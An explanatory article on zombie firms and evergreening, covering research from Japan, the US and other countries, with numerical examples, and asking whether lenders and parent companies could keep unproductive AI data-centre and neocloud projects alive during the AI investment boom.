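# Could the AI investment boom keep unproductive firms alive and misallocate capital?

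## Zombie firms, misallocated capital and the companies of the AI boom

A zombie firm is a company that stays in business although it persistently earns too little to cover its debts. The term entered economics through research on Japan, where share and land prices collapsed in the early 1990s and banks kept lending to customers who could no longer repay them. Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008), in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, explained how this lending hurt other companies. Normally, a company that falls behind its competitors sheds workers, loses market share and eventually closes, sells itself or goes bankrupt. Economists call this exit, and it frees buildings, staff and credit for companies that can do more with them. In Japan, the banks' support blocked exit. The zombie firms held on to workers and kept selling at low prices, which reduced the profits of better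 firms and kept others from opening. Capital and labour were misallocated, meaning they produced less than they would have elsewhere.

Companies are investing in artificial intelligence on a scale with few precedents. Many of the recipients lose money, which is normal in most young industries and not alarming by itself. The risk is that lenders, shareholders, parent companies and suppliers may each have reasons to keep funding AI projects that ought to close, and nobody forces them to stop while money is plentiful. Chips, electricity and engineers would then stay with the wrong projects, and projects that should have closed one at a time could close together when funding becomes scarce.

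Differences in timing and funding weaken the comparison with Japan. In *Zombie Lending*, a survey of the research, Acharya, Crosignani and colleagues (2021) found that banks usually begin to prop up failing borrowers after a large economic shock. AI companies in December 2026 are in an upswing, and much of their money comes from shareholders or a parent company's profits. The Japanese mechanism is still worth looking for in AI, but showing that it exists there requires separate evidence.

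### Who pays whom, and how much

Consumers and businesses pay application startups, which build products on AI models, and AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the models. The startups also pay the labs to use their models. The labs rent computing power from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle), and from neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips and usually borrow heavily to buy them. Hyperscalers and neoclouds buy these chips, known as GPUs, mainly from Nvidia, and they build or lease the data centres that house them. All these companies get funding from shareholders, banks, bond investors and private credit funds, which are investment funds that lend directly to companies.

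*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating and could not support large infrastructure loans on their own. When they sign contracts to rent computing power from hyperscalers, they in effect benefit from the hyperscalers' good credit too.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure (capex), meaning long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That was 84% more than a year earlier, and the four expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Until recently their businesses earned more than enough to cover this spending, but that surplus is disappearing. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left over after capex,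 fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, predicted this shift from cash to debt, with private credit playing a fast-growing role. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that hyperscalers' extra computing needs will cost roughly $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028, and that outside investors will supply more than half of it.

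Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48%. Microsoft's finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply. There is no sign of idle capacity in these figures, but they don't show whether customers can afford to keep buying.

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that planned AI investment in the United States could reach about 2.8% of GDP a year. American railroad building averaged 2.4% between 1865 and 1890, the interstate highways 1.6%, electrification 1.1%, and the telecom and fibre boom of 1996–2003 0.8%. The estimate is based on a 200-megawatt AI campus that costs about $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for the power supply and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. Developers have announced or planned up to 200 gigawatts of new US capacity by 2032, equivalent to a thousand such campuses, or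 $8.2 trillion. The 2.8% figure spreads that spending over eight years and assumes nominal GDP grows 5% a year.

Unlike the railroad figure, which covers completed construction, the AI figure is a total of announced plans. The United States has about 50 gigawatts of data centres today and another 36 under construction, so adding 200 more is very ambitious. If developers completed half of that, the share would be 1.4%, below the highways' share but still well above telecom's. The mix of spending also differs from the earlier booms. About two-thirds of the money goes into computing equipment, which newer chips can make obsolete within years, and this will affect what a closed project is worth.

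### Three tests for a zombie firm

Economists have no single test for a zombie. Caballero and colleagues wanted to measure the harm that zombies do to other firms, and this shaped their definition. Had they picked out firms by low profits, then industries full of zombies would have shown low profits by construction. So they ignored profits and looked for cheap credit. For each firm they worked out R\*, the least interest that even an excellent borrower could expect to pay:

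R\* = (short-term prime rate × short-term bank loans) + (average long-term prime rate over five years × long-term bank loans) + (lowest coupon on any convertible bond in five years × bonds outstanding)

The prime rate is what banks charge their best customers, and the loans and bonds are those on the firm's books at the end of the previous year. They then subtracted R\* from the interest the firm actually paid and divided the difference by its total borrowing. A negative result means the firm paid less than the best borrowers would, and it counts as a zombie that year.

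The three economists acknowledge that this test misses some kinds of help. If a bank makes a new loan at a normal rate and the firm uses it to pay off an old one, the test does not detect it. The test can also miss help that does not come as credit, such as equity, a form of support that predates the AI boom. When the economists searched Japanese newspapers for rescues, they found 120 cases with clear details, and in 29 of them the help included the purchase of new shares.

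Adalet McGowan, Andrews and Millot, writing for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, proposed a second test that needs only a firm's accounts and its age. A firm is a zombie if it is at least ten years old and its interest coverage ratio (operating profit divided by interest due) has been below one for at least three years in a row. The age condition excludes young companies because they may need time before their investments pay off.

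*The rise of zombie firms* (Banerjee and Hofmann, 2018) applied the OECD test to listed companies in 14 countries and found that the typical zombie had a higher Tobin's q than the typical healthy firm. Tobin's q is the market value of a firm's assets divided by the cost of replacing them, so investors were more hopeful about the supposed zombies than about the other firms. Banerjee and Hofmann therefore added the condition that a firm's q must also be below the median for its sector in that year. A later version dropped the age limit and required both interest coverage below one and low q for two years in a row.

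They also gave three reasons for avoiding the interest-rate test. Outsiders can seldom tell exactly which loans are cheap, a bank may favour an old customer for ordinary commercial reasons, and when interest rates are close to zero, a subsidised loan would need a rate of zero or below.

### Weak accounts and weak businesses

All of these tests rely on financial records, but a productive firm can still have bad accounts. *Lending to Unhealthy Firms in Japan during the Lost Decade* (Chakraborty and Peek, 2016) distinguishes financial distress from technical distress. A firm in financial distress performs poorly on measures such as return on assets. A firm in technical distress has low total factor productivity, meaning that it produces little from its labour and capital taken together. A loan may help a productive firm survive a cash shortage or reorganise, and such a loan does not misallocate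 capital. A loan to an unproductive firm may only cover its continuing losses.

The evidence on Japanese manufacturers looks different when firms with weak accounts are separated from unproductive ones. Banks lent more to firms with weak accounts during the 1990s crisis, but they had done so to a similar extent during the 1980s boom, which suggests that firms short of cash simply ask for more loans. Chakraborty and Peek still found substantial lending to unproductive firms, mostly by banks that were in trouble themselves, but judged that the misallocation may have been less widespread than people had thought.

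The choice of test affects the results. Acharya and colleagues applied the OECD test, the later Banerjee–Hofmann test and their own measure based on low interest coverage to American listed companies from 2004 to 2020. They ran each test as it stood and again with the added condition that the firm paid less interest on its debt than the median company rated AA or better. When the definition included this cheap-credit condition, healthy firms invested less and hired more slowly in industries with more zombies, but the estimated effects were close to zero without it.

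The weak firms without cheap credit paid 10.9% on their debt on average, against 7.0% for healthy firms, because lenders charged them for the risk. This evidence suggests that having many struggling firms does little damage to other firms as long as funders price the risk properly, and that the damage starts when someone supplies money on terms that a firm's prospects do not justify. The result comes from one country's listed companies, and Banerjee and Hofmann did find harm in the 14 countries they studied, using a test that ignores the cost of credit. Still, it is a reason to examine the terms on which AI companies are funded rather than the size of their losses.

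### The tests applied to AI companies

None of the tests flags the companies people worry about most. The table applies the tests to three typical cases, with CoreWeave representing the neoclouds.

| | Interest below the best borrowers' rate | Coverage below one for three years, age ten or more | The same, plus Tobin's q below the sector median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young AI lab that lives on share sales | Escapes: it has no debt on which to measure a rate | Escapes: it owes no interest, and is too young | Escapes: it owes no interest, is too young, and investors value it highly |
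| Neocloud with heavy debt | Escapes: it pays well above the best rates | Escapes for now: coverage is about 0.24, but the company is nine years old | Escapes on age; in the version without an age limit, the share price decides |
| Loss-making AI division of a hyperscaler | Escapes: the parent does the borrowing | Escapes: the parent's profits cover the interest | Escapes: it has no share price of its own |

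The lab avoids being classified as a zombie mainly because shares carry no interest. A company without debt has no interest to cover, however much it loses, and the cheap-credit test would require dividing by zero. Anthropic, founded in 2021, is also too young to count as a zombie, but OpenAI, founded in 2015, no longer is.

Of the AI boom's companies, CoreWeave comes closest to the standard definition of a zombie firm. In the third quarter of 2026, it had operating income of $207 million against interest of $846 million (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). In the second quarter, its adjusted operating income, which leaves out share-based pay, was $128 million against $640 million of interest, and a year before that it was $200 million against $267 million. If operating income stays below interest through 2027, CoreWeave will meet the OECD test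 for a zombie firm at about the time it turns ten.

Its lenders, however, are not doing it favours. The third-quarter interest works out at about 7% a year on debt of $46.9 billion. CoreWeave is also negotiating a loan, tied to customer contracts, at 7% to 7.5%, and Dina notes that its junk bonds yield about twice that. By Van Nieuwerburgh's reckoning, Meta could have borrowed at around 5.5% in late 2025. In the terms of the American study, CoreWeave looks like a weak firm that pays for its risk. (One complication is that it raised $4.2 billion in the same quarter through convertible notes, which lenders can swap for shares and which therefore carry low interest. A company that leaned heavily on them could seem to enjoy a subsidy when its lenders had merely taken part of their reward in another form. Caballero and colleagues allowed for this in their formula.)

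A hyperscaler's AI division is hard to distinguish from the rest of the company. At the end of 2025, Meta's balance-sheet debt was 25% of its assets at book value and about 4% at market value, so it could fund a losing project for years without any lender noticing.

A high share price is weak evidence that any of these companies has good prospects. Banerjee and Hofmann note that shares resemble an option on the firm's value, so greater risk can raise Tobin's q without better prospects. In the model in Caballero (2026), *Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, high valuations raise q, a high q makes it profitable to build, and the extra capital helps to justify the valuations, but only while investors go on believing in them together. If something like this is happening, a high q in 2026 reflects shared optimism and is a poor guide to whether a particular company would merit funding if that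 optimism disappeared.

### A test for shielded projects

A usable test for AI can't depend on loans, share prices or a firm's age, and it has to apply to a project inside a company as well as to a whole firm. It compares a project's continuation value with its closure value. The continuation value is what the project should earn from today, minus what it will still cost to run and finish, ignoring money already spent. The closure value is what stopping would recover, such as the resale price of chips and buildings and the worth of the staff and power supply to someone else, minus the cost of breaking contracts. A project is weak if its continuation value is below its closure value, and shielded if it is weak but its funder still gains from not stopping it.

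Suppose the owner of Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 billion campus has spent $6 billion and needs $2.2 billion more to finish. The figures other than the $8.2 billion are invented. Once open, the campus should earn $5 billion after running costs, so its continuation value is $2.8 billion. Selling everything today would bring in $2 billion, so the owner should finish, even though the campus will lose $3.2 billion over its life. If a glut of computing power cuts the expected earnings to $3.5 billion, the continuation value falls to $1.3 billion and the owner should sell.

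Whether that happens depends on who is paying. Suppose a bank has lent the project $4 billion and would have to lend the remaining $2.2 billion as well. If it closes the campus, it recovers $2 billion and must report a $2 billion loss immediately. If it carries on, it can expect to end up $0.7 billion worse off than if it had closed the campus, but it keeps the loss out of its accounts for now. A strong bank would close the campus, but a bank that could not survive reporting the loss may keep lending, which would shield the campus. A parent company protecting its share price or a chipmaker protecting a customer could face a similar temptation.

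A startup that loses money but has good prospects is different from a zombie firm. It may own little that anyone would buy, but its backers are right to keep funding it if its expected earnings exceed its remaining costs. Weak projects can also get funding without anyone shielding them. Investors who wrongly expect AI revenue to triple will misallocate capital to projects that should close. They will stop when they notice their mistake, whereas a funder who gains from delay has a reason not to notice.

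The test is harder to apply than the older ones because continuation value has to be estimated from forecasts of AI demand, on which informed people disagree widely. Delay can also change the result. Chips lose value quickly, so the closure value of a half-finished campus falls while its owner hesitates, and a project that should have closed last year may be worth finishing this year because closing it would now recover so little.

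Outsiders can observe who puts in new money and on what terms. When a lender with no existing stake funds a project at a price that reflects its risk, that is decent evidence against shielding. Money from someone who would suffer if the project stopped is much weaker evidence that it should continue. CoreWeave has both kinds of funding. Outside lenders will lend to it, but at yields so high that its finance chief has ruled out new unsecured borrowing by the parent company at those rates through 2027. It also expects about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over three months from its customers, who need the capacity it is building.

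## Why lenders keep failing borrowers alive

Lenders sometimes give a failing borrower more credit or easier terms to avoid recognising a loss. Economists call this evergreening, or forbearance lending. It usually starts when the borrower can't make an interest payment.

### From a missed payment to a new loan

Suppose a Japanese company in the 1990s owes its bank ¥10 billion and cannot pay this year's interest of ¥300 million. If it misses the payment, the bank has to report the loan as nonperforming and set money aside for the likely loss. That reduces the bank's profit and therefore its capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The bank is already close to the minimum capital that regulators require, so it lends the company another ¥300 million, which the company uses to pay the interest. The loan counts as healthy for another year, but the company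 now owes ¥10.3 billion and will need a slightly bigger loan to pay next year's interest.

In *Unnatural Selection*, Peek and Rosengren (2003) described this mechanism and noted that, because Japan's interest rates were low, a small amount of new credit was enough to keep a company alive.

A bank could also soften the terms of the old loan. According to Caballero and colleagues, a bank that rolled over a bad loan had to classify it as "at risk", which usually meant holding reserves of 70% of its value. If the bank restructured the loan, for instance by cutting the interest, it could classify the loan as needing "special attention" and hold reserves of 15% at most, even though the new label did not improve the borrower's business. Of the 120 rescues they found in Japanese newspapers, 44 involved forgiving debt, 36 involved lower interest, and only 19 involved new loans.

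This lending could not have lasted without tolerant regulators. Peek and Rosengren argue that the Japanese government did not want to force banks to admit their losses because it would have had to pay for bailouts and accept a wave of bankruptcies. As late as 1997, the Ministry of Finance insisted that the banks would need no public money. Banks that cut off weak customers also risked public blame for deepening the recession, and after 1998 the government pressed them to lend more to small and medium-sized firms. By the early 2000s, about 30% of the listed companies that Caballero and colleagues studied were receiving subsidised credit. Kashyap, one of those colleagues, argued in Chicago Booth's *Zombie Lending in Japan* that the damage would have been much smaller if the banks had cut their losses in 1994 instead of ignoring them until 1997.

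### Which banks lent more to failing firms

Peek and Rosengren matched lenders to companies on the Tokyo stock exchange from 1993 to 1999 and estimated how likely each bank was to increase its loans to each company from one year to the next. Companies with lower returns on assets and less ready cash were more likely to get extra credit. Banks whose reported capital was less than one percentage point above the required minimum were the most likely to increase their loans, followed by banks one to two points above it. There was somewhat weaker evidence that these banks also favoured the weakest companies more than other banks did. A bank's share price, which reflects its real health, made no significant difference in this test. Peek and Rosengren concluded that banks were protecting the appearance of adequate capital.

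Business ties also encouraged lenders to support weak companies. Most large Japanese companies had a main bank, which took the lead in monitoring them, and many belonged to a keiretsu, a group of companies linked by shareholdings and trade. Peek and Rosengren compared seven types of lender and found that a low return on assets made new loans significantly more likely from six of them, with the strongest effect among main banks. The exception was nonbank lenders, such as insurers, from outside the borrower's keiretsu. These lenders had the least reason to rescue the borrower.

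Some of this may reflect demand, because failing companies need cash and ask for it. But they would presumably ask outside lenders too, and the outside nonbanks did not respond as the main banks did. The banks also weren't using inside knowledge to support sound companies through temporary trouble, since between 1996 and 1998, companies that had received more loans saw their share prices fall by about 2.4% over the following year, after allowing for the average change in prices.

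### A bank with nothing left to lose

A bank might hide a loss to protect its reported capital, but its owners can also gain from lending more to a borrower that everyone can see is failing. Suppose a bank has 100 in safe assets and a failing loan of 100, funded with 190 of deposits and 10 of shareholders' equity. If it closes the borrower, it recovers 40 and has 140 in assets, 50 less than it owes its depositors. The shareholders get nothing, and the depositors, or the government that guarantees their money, lose 50.

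Alternatively, the bank could take 10 from its safe assets and lend it to the borrower. The borrower then has a 30% chance of recovering and repaying 110. Otherwise the bank gets back only 20. The expected repayment is 0.3 × 110 + 0.7 × 20 = 47, and subtracting the new 10 leaves 37. Closing recovers 40, so the borrower ought to close.

The shareholders do better if the bank keeps lending. If the borrower recovers, the bank has 90 in safe assets and 110 from the loan, pays its depositors 190 and keeps 10. If the borrower fails, the shareholders get nothing, the same as under closure. Their expected gain from lending is 0.3 × 10 = 3. Depositors or the government face a 70% chance of losing 80, an expected loss of 56, compared with 50 under closure. Their expected loss rises by 6, of which 3 goes to the shareholders and 3 is wasted.

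The bank's books also look fine after the new loan. It reports 90 in safe assets and a loan of 110, so its equity is still 10. Admitting even a small part of the problem would have made it insolvent, since a 15% reserve on the original loan would have exceeded its equity.

More equity would change the decision, but only if the owners bear nearly all of the loss themselves. If the same bank had 80 of equity and 120 of deposits, it could survive the loss, with 20 left after closing the borrower, but its shareholders would expect 0.3 × 80 = 24 from lending and would still gamble. With 90 of equity and 110 of deposits, they would keep 30 by closing and expect 27 by lending, so they would close.

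### Protecting an old loan

A healthy lender can also have reasons to evergreen. *Evergreening* (Faria-e-Castro, Paul and Sánchez, 2023) models a bank that has plenty of capital, knows everything about the company it lends to and faces no regulator. The bank holds the company's existing debt and knows that the company will close and default on that debt if new credit is too expensive.

Suppose the company owes the bank 100, needs another 200 for a year, and will close unless it can borrow at 2% when the market rate is 5%. Lending at 2% costs the bank 6 in lost interest but saves the old loan of 100. A lender without an old loan to save would charge 5% and let the company go. In the model, the bank's gain from keeping the company open is

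b − b′ × (Q − β)

where b is the old debt, b′ is what the company promises to repay on the new loan, Q is the amount the bank lends today per unit of promised repayment, and β is the amount competing lenders would offer. Here the promised repayment is 204, Q is about 0.980 and β about 0.952, so the gain is roughly 94.

A company with little debt pays the market rate. As its debt rises or its productivity falls, it needs a bigger discount to stay open, and the bank grants one, so weaker companies get better terms. Once the discount would cost the bank more than the old debt is worth, the bank lets the company close.

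The three economists looked for the pattern in Federal Reserve records of large American banks' loans from late 2014 to 2019, a period of steady growth in which banks had ample capital. They compared banks lending to the same company in the same quarter, so that the company's overall demand for credit could not explain the differences. They counted a company as distressed if the banks' average estimate of its chance of default was in the top tenth, above 3.89%. Banks that held more of a healthy company's debt increased their lending to it by less, while banks that held more of a distressed company's debt increased their lending to it by more. Moving from a lender that held none of a company's debt to one that held all of it raised credit growth over two quarters by about 46 percentage points more for a distressed company than for a healthy one, and lowered the interest rate by almost a percentage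 point more. If distressed companies had merely been asking their biggest lender for more money, its rates should have risen.

The 46-point estimate is an extrapolation to an extreme case, and it relies on only 539 observations of distressed companies out of 8,647. It covers only term loans, which run for a fixed period, and companies with more than one bank. When the economists added credit lines, the interest rates suggested that demand for credit might be driving the results. Still, the direction of the effect is consistent across their main checks. They also fitted a larger model to the American economy and estimate that evergreening lowers total factor productivity by around 0.25%, mostly because companies grow too large.

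In their model, the companies that get a discount are risky, so they still pay more than sound companies, but less than they would without the lender's help. *Do Banks Lend to Distressed Firms?* (San Francisco Fed, 2023) warns that a test for evergreened loans may therefore miss much of the problem if it counts only companies paying less than the safe rate. CoreWeave's 7% rate does not settle whether its lenders are shielding it, since a lender with no previous stake might charge more for the same loan.

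### Waiting under uncertainty

Lenders may also keep a failing borrower going because the future is uncertain. *Uncertainty Creates Zombie Firms* (Aretz, Campello and colleagues, 2025) models an industry that switches between expansions with low uncertainty and recessions with high uncertainty. When a company's profit no longer covers its interest, its lenders can either sell it for an uncertain price or accept whatever it can pay until it can afford a higher rate that makes up for the missed payments. They wait if waiting is worth more than selling, and a sale usually brings in less during a recession.

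Waiting can be sensible if the business is likely to recover, but a government guarantee can distort the decision by protecting the lender from the worst outcomes. Suppose a lender can recover 40 by closing a borrower. If it waits, the loan has a 30% chance of being worth 90 and a 70% chance of being worth 10, an average of 34, so the lender closes the borrower. If the government guarantees that the lender will get back at least 20, waiting is worth 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 20 = 41 to the lender. It now waits, although the loan itself is still worth only 34 on average. If the loan were certain to be worth 34, the guarantee would never apply and the lender would still close the borrower.

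Aretz and colleagues tested their ideas on American public companies and their loan contracts. They counted a company as a zombie if its interest coverage was below one and its Altman Z-score, a measure of bankruptcy risk calculated from its accounts, was below zero. A stricter version also required subsidised credit. Zombies paid lower spreads than comparable companies in their industries, pledged collateral less often and were more likely to borrow from a single lender. Their terms were even better when uncertainty was high, as the model predicts.

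But in the same data, these loans came from smaller, riskier banks with less capital. Although the model doesn't require a weak bank, the banks making these loans often were weak, so the evidence can't distinguish patience from the gamble in the earlier example. The model also depends heavily on the guarantee. Without one, a lender can gain no more than the agreed payments while its losses can grow, so it dislikes uncertainty.

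### Banks and nonbanks in the United States

The most direct evidence against evergreening by American banks comes from Favara, Minoiu and Perez-Orive (2024), in *Zombie Lending to U.S. Firms*. They used the roughly 70% fall in the oil price in 2014 and 2015 as a shock that lenders had not caused. Among companies that had high debt and interest coverage below one before the shock, they compared those in the oil sector with those elsewhere, before and after the price fell.

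Banks cut lending to the distressed oil companies by 13.4% more than to other firms and charged them about a quarter of a percentage point more, whereas evergreening banks would be expected to ease terms. Banks with thin capital cut loans the most, by 21.4%, against 8.2% at better-capitalised banks, which is the opposite of what happened in Japan. The overall pattern was the same from 2014 to 2019 for companies outside the oil episode.

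This seems to contradict Faria-e-Castro and colleagues, who used the same Federal Reserve records for much of the same period, but the two teams measured different things. Favara and colleagues measured how banks treated distressed companies on average, and judged a bank's exposure by the size of the loan relative to the bank's equity. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues compared lenders that had lent to the same company, and judged exposure by each lender's share of that company's debt. Both findings could hold if banks pull back overall while the bank with the most to lose pulls back least, or even lends more. Together, the results suggest that large American banks seldom behave as Japanese banks did, and that any evergreening is most likely where one lender holds most of a company's debt.

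After the oil shock, investment funds, insurers and other nonbanks were close to 8% more likely than banks to make a new loan to a distressed oil company. On syndicated loans, which several lenders share, distressed oil companies paid spreads 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points lower than other companies did when at least one lender was a nonbank. Favara and colleagues suggest that stricter capital rules pushed risky lending from banks to lenders that aren't subject to those rules.

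Nonbanks' cheap loans to distressed American companies may not have been evergreening. Favara and colleagues did not show that the nonbanks were protecting old loans, and a fund with no capital requirement has less need to hide a loss from a regulator. The nonbanks may just have wanted risk, or misjudged it. In Japan, nonbanks without ties to the borrower were the only group that did not favour failing companies. The cheap loans also did not keep many of the American companies alive. Over two years, distressed companies that had been losing sales were about twice as likely to file for bankruptcy as other distressed companies. Favara and colleagues attribute this to an efficient bankruptcy system, which gives lenders less reason to keep failing companies going.

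### Cheap money

*The rise of zombie firms*, by Banerjee and Hofmann, gives three reasons why low interest rates make it easier for banks to put off a loss. When rates fall, a bank gives up less by leaving money in a bad loan, because other investments also pay little. The bank can also fund the loan more cheaply. Finally, the distant repayments it hopes for are worth more today, which makes waiting look better than selling the collateral.

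In the 14 countries Banerjee and Hofmann studied, the share of listed companies that met the OECD test for zombies rose from about 2% in the late 1980s to about 12% in 2016, and the chance that a zombie would still be one a year later rose from 60% to 85%. They found that falling interest rates had a bigger effect in industries that depend more on outside funding, but the ten-point fall in rates since the mid-1980s may explain only around 17% of the rise in zombies. Zombies may also have helped to lower rates by slowing productivity growth, and Favara and colleagues saw no meaningful rise in American zombies during the years of low interest rates after the 2008 crisis. *Zombie Lending and Policy Traps*, a model by Acharya, Lenzu and Wang, suggests a narrower danger, which is that very loose monetary policy combined with lenient supervision after a large shock can lead weak banks to fund weak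 companies.

Low interest rates are a poor explanation for lenders' behavior in the AI boom, given the high rates CoreWeave pays. A debt of 100 serviced entirely with new loans grows to about 110 in ten years at 1% interest and to about 197 at 7%. Tighter monetary policy makes this practice, known as evergreening, more expensive to sustain, but it also causes more borrowers to miss payments.

### When to expect evergreening

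These findings give a set of conditions to look for among the lenders to AI data centres. Lenders are more likely to keep a failing borrower alive when:

- reporting the loss would use up most of the lender's equity or take it below a required level of capital;
- one lender holds most of the borrower's debt, or also owns shares in it or trades with it;
- closing the borrower would recover little, or would mean selling collateral into a falling market, a fear that *Zombie Lending Due to the Fear of Fire Sales* (2021) links to American lending when property prices fall;
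- the borrower's prospects are very uncertain and a government or another guarantor would bear part of the loss;
- accounting rules or regulators let the lender postpone the loss, and bankruptcy is slow;
- interest rates are low, although this matters less than the rest.

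## How surviving weak firms affect healthy ones

Keeping a failing company alive costs its lender money and may also hurt its competitors. Economists call the harm to competitors congestion. Caballero and colleagues built a small model of congestion to explain why Japan recovered so slowly in the 1990s. Most later research on the subject either uses their method or disputes it.

### An industry with and without support

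Scaled to round numbers, the model describes an industry with 500 established firms and another 500 that could enter. Every year each of these 1,000 firms draws a productivity score at random between 0 and 1, and its profit is

score + s − N

Here N is the number of operating firms, in thousands, and s covers conditions that affect all of them, such as demand or the cost of materials. N has a minus sign because every additional firm takes customers from the others or raises their labour and supply costs. New firms have better technology than established ones, but the cost of entering exactly cancels that advantage, so the same formula applies to both. Without outside help, a firm operates only if its profit is above zero.

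In a normal year, s is 0 and 500 firms operate, so a firm needs a score above 0.5. Half of the established firms fall short and close, and half of the potential entrants replace them. Then a recession lowers s to −0.1. The table compares what happens if banks let firms close with what happens if they cover enough losses to keep closures at the old level.

| | Before the recession | Recession, no support | Recession, with support |
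|---|---|---|---|
| Established firms that close | 250 | 275 | 250 |
| New firms that open | 250 | 225 | 217 |
| Firms in operation | 500 | 450 | 467 |
| Score an established firm needs | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Score a new firm needs | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.567 |
| Average score of operating firms | 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.765 |

Without support, an established firm that draws 0.51 closes, and a potential entrant that draws 0.56 opens with a profit of 0.01. With support, the established firm loses about 0.057 but stays open because its bank covers the loss. The entrant would lose about 0.007 because 17 more firms would be competing with it, so it stays out and the less productive firm operates in its place.

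When banks support weak firms, they also cause more firms to need support. About 33 established firms now depend on their banks. Around 8 of them scored above 0.55 and would have made a profit on their own if the banks had let the weaker firms close.

If the banks don't intervene, the wave of closures passes. The surviving firms earn more because they have fewer rivals, and the industry settles at about 435 firms. About 233 firms then open and 233 close each year, both fewer than before the recession.

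The harm in this model comes from the minus sign in front of N, which the three economists assumed. This is reasonable for firms competing for the same customers or inputs, such as data-centre owners bidding for the same electricity. It fits less well when a weak firm supplies parts that other firms can't easily get elsewhere.

### The Japanese evidence

To test the model, Caballero and colleagues followed between 1,844 and 2,506 listed companies from 1981 to 2002. The 30% of firms that received subsidised credit in the early 2000s, the "zombies", held about 15% of all the companies' assets, so they were smaller than average. Zombies' share of assets rose from about 3% before 1994 to about 10% in the late 1990s and after in manufacturing, and from 4% to 20% in construction. Manufacturers faced foreign competition, which made them expensive to protect, and foreign companies took over several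 of the troubled carmakers.

The economists then asked whether healthy firms did worse in industries with more zombies. They estimated this equation for investment, and similar ones for hiring and productivity:

investment = industry average + year average + a × healthy + b × zombie share + c × (healthy × zombie share)

"Healthy" is 1 for a firm that is not a zombie and 0 for one that is, and the zombie share is the proportion of the industry's assets that zombies hold. The coefficient b measures how much all firms' investment changes as the zombie share rises, and c measures the extra change for healthy firms. For investment, b was −0.137 and c was −0.089, so a 10-percentage-point rise in the zombie share lowers a healthy firm's annual investment by about 2.3% of its capital. A typical healthy wholesaler invested about 12% of its capital a year, so it would cut investment by almost a fifth.

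From these estimates, the economists calculated how much more healthy firms would have invested between 1993 and 2002 if the zombie share had stayed at its earlier average. They put the loss at between 4% and 36% of normal investment a year, depending on the industry and on whether both coefficients measure harm from zombies. If both do, healthy wholesalers lost about 36% and healthy retailers about 10%. If b just reflects industries going through bad times, only c should count, and the losses fall to about 14% for wholesalers and 4% for retailers.

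To check that second possibility, they gave each industry a separate average for each year, which removes anything that affects all of an industry's firms equally. This makes b impossible to estimate, but c barely changed for investment. The effect on hiring was no longer statistically convincing after they also allowed for each firm's sales growth.

### How many zombies there are and what becomes of them

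Adalet McGowan, Andrews and Millot (2018), in *The Walking Dead?*, looked for similar effects in other rich countries, using their test based on age and interest coverage. They found that zombies' share of resources had grown since the mid-2000s. Where zombies held more of an industry's capital, the typical healthy firm invested less and hired more slowly, and less capital moved to more productive firms. They say congestion can also keep new firms out and slow the growth of young ones that do get in.

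Banerjee and Hofmann's *Corporate zombies* (2020) has the longest count. It applies their two-year test of low interest coverage and low Tobin's q to almost 32,000 listed companies in 14 countries. Zombies rose from about 4% of companies in the late 1980s to 15% in 2017. Their numbers jumped after recessions and fell back only partway. Most are small, and in 2017 they held 8% of listed companies' physical capital and employed 5% of their workers. The share of companies that were zombies ranged from about 3% in Japan to around 30% in Australia and Canada, where more than two-thirds of the zombies were commodity companies.

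In *The Rise of the Walking Dead*, a study for the International Monetary Fund, Albuquerque and Iyer (2023) used a stricter test that also requires high debt and falling sales. By their count, zombies rose from 6% of listed companies in 2000 to over 10% in 2021, and from 1% of private companies in 1997 to over 5% in 2020. They think the private share is lower because weak private companies close sooner.

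Most zombie firms either recover or exit. Of the 12,727 cases that Banerjee and Hofmann identified from the mid-1980s on, 8,060 (roughly 60%) recovered and 2,955 (roughly 25%) exited through bankruptcy, merger or takeover. The rest were still zombies when the data ended. Closing every company as soon as it met the test for a zombie would have closed nearly three that later recovered for every one that later exited.

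The recoveries were often weak, though. To count as recovered, a company needed two years of either adequate interest coverage or above-median Tobin's q, so a higher share price could be enough. In 2017, a recovered company had a 17% chance of becoming a zombie again within a year, compared with about 3% for a company that had never been one. Recovered companies also increased their staff by about 1.5% a year, compared with 4.4% for companies that had never been zombies.

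A 60% recovery rate does not show that waiting was the right choice, because the choice also depends on how much a recovered company is worth. Suppose closing a company today would bring in 40, and keeping it going costs another 10. It has a 60% chance of recovering, and if it fails it will leave 20. If a recovered company is worth 80, waiting is worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 − 10 = 46, which is better than closing. If the recovered company is fragile and worth only 60, waiting is worth 34, and closing is better. Banerjee and Hofmann's evidence suggests that recovered companies are often worth less than a lender would hope.

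Early closure can also remove the wrong companies. The zombies that exited were, on average, more productive and lost less money than the ones that stayed, but they had more debt and paid more interest. Takeovers may explain some of the performance gap, since buyers presumably prefer better companies. When debt determines which companies close, a poor business funded by shareholders can outlast a better one funded by lenders. This is a concern for the AI industry, where companies rely on very different kinds of funding.

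Besides closing or waiting, a weak company can reduce its debts, sell its weak divisions and keep the rest. The OECD working paper *Fear the walking dead* found that lower barriers to exit and restructuring made exit work better and helped the most productive zombie firms to restructure. Two years of poor accounts give a lender deciding early good reason to examine a company closely, but they are too crude a measure to justify shutting it.

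### How the usual test can find harm that isn't there

Most of the evidence that zombie firms hurt healthy ones comes from versions of the Japanese regression. Schivardi, Sette and Tabellini (2020) argue in *Identifying the Real Effects of Zombie Lending* that this regression can show harm even when zombies do none, because a bad year changes which firms count as zombies.

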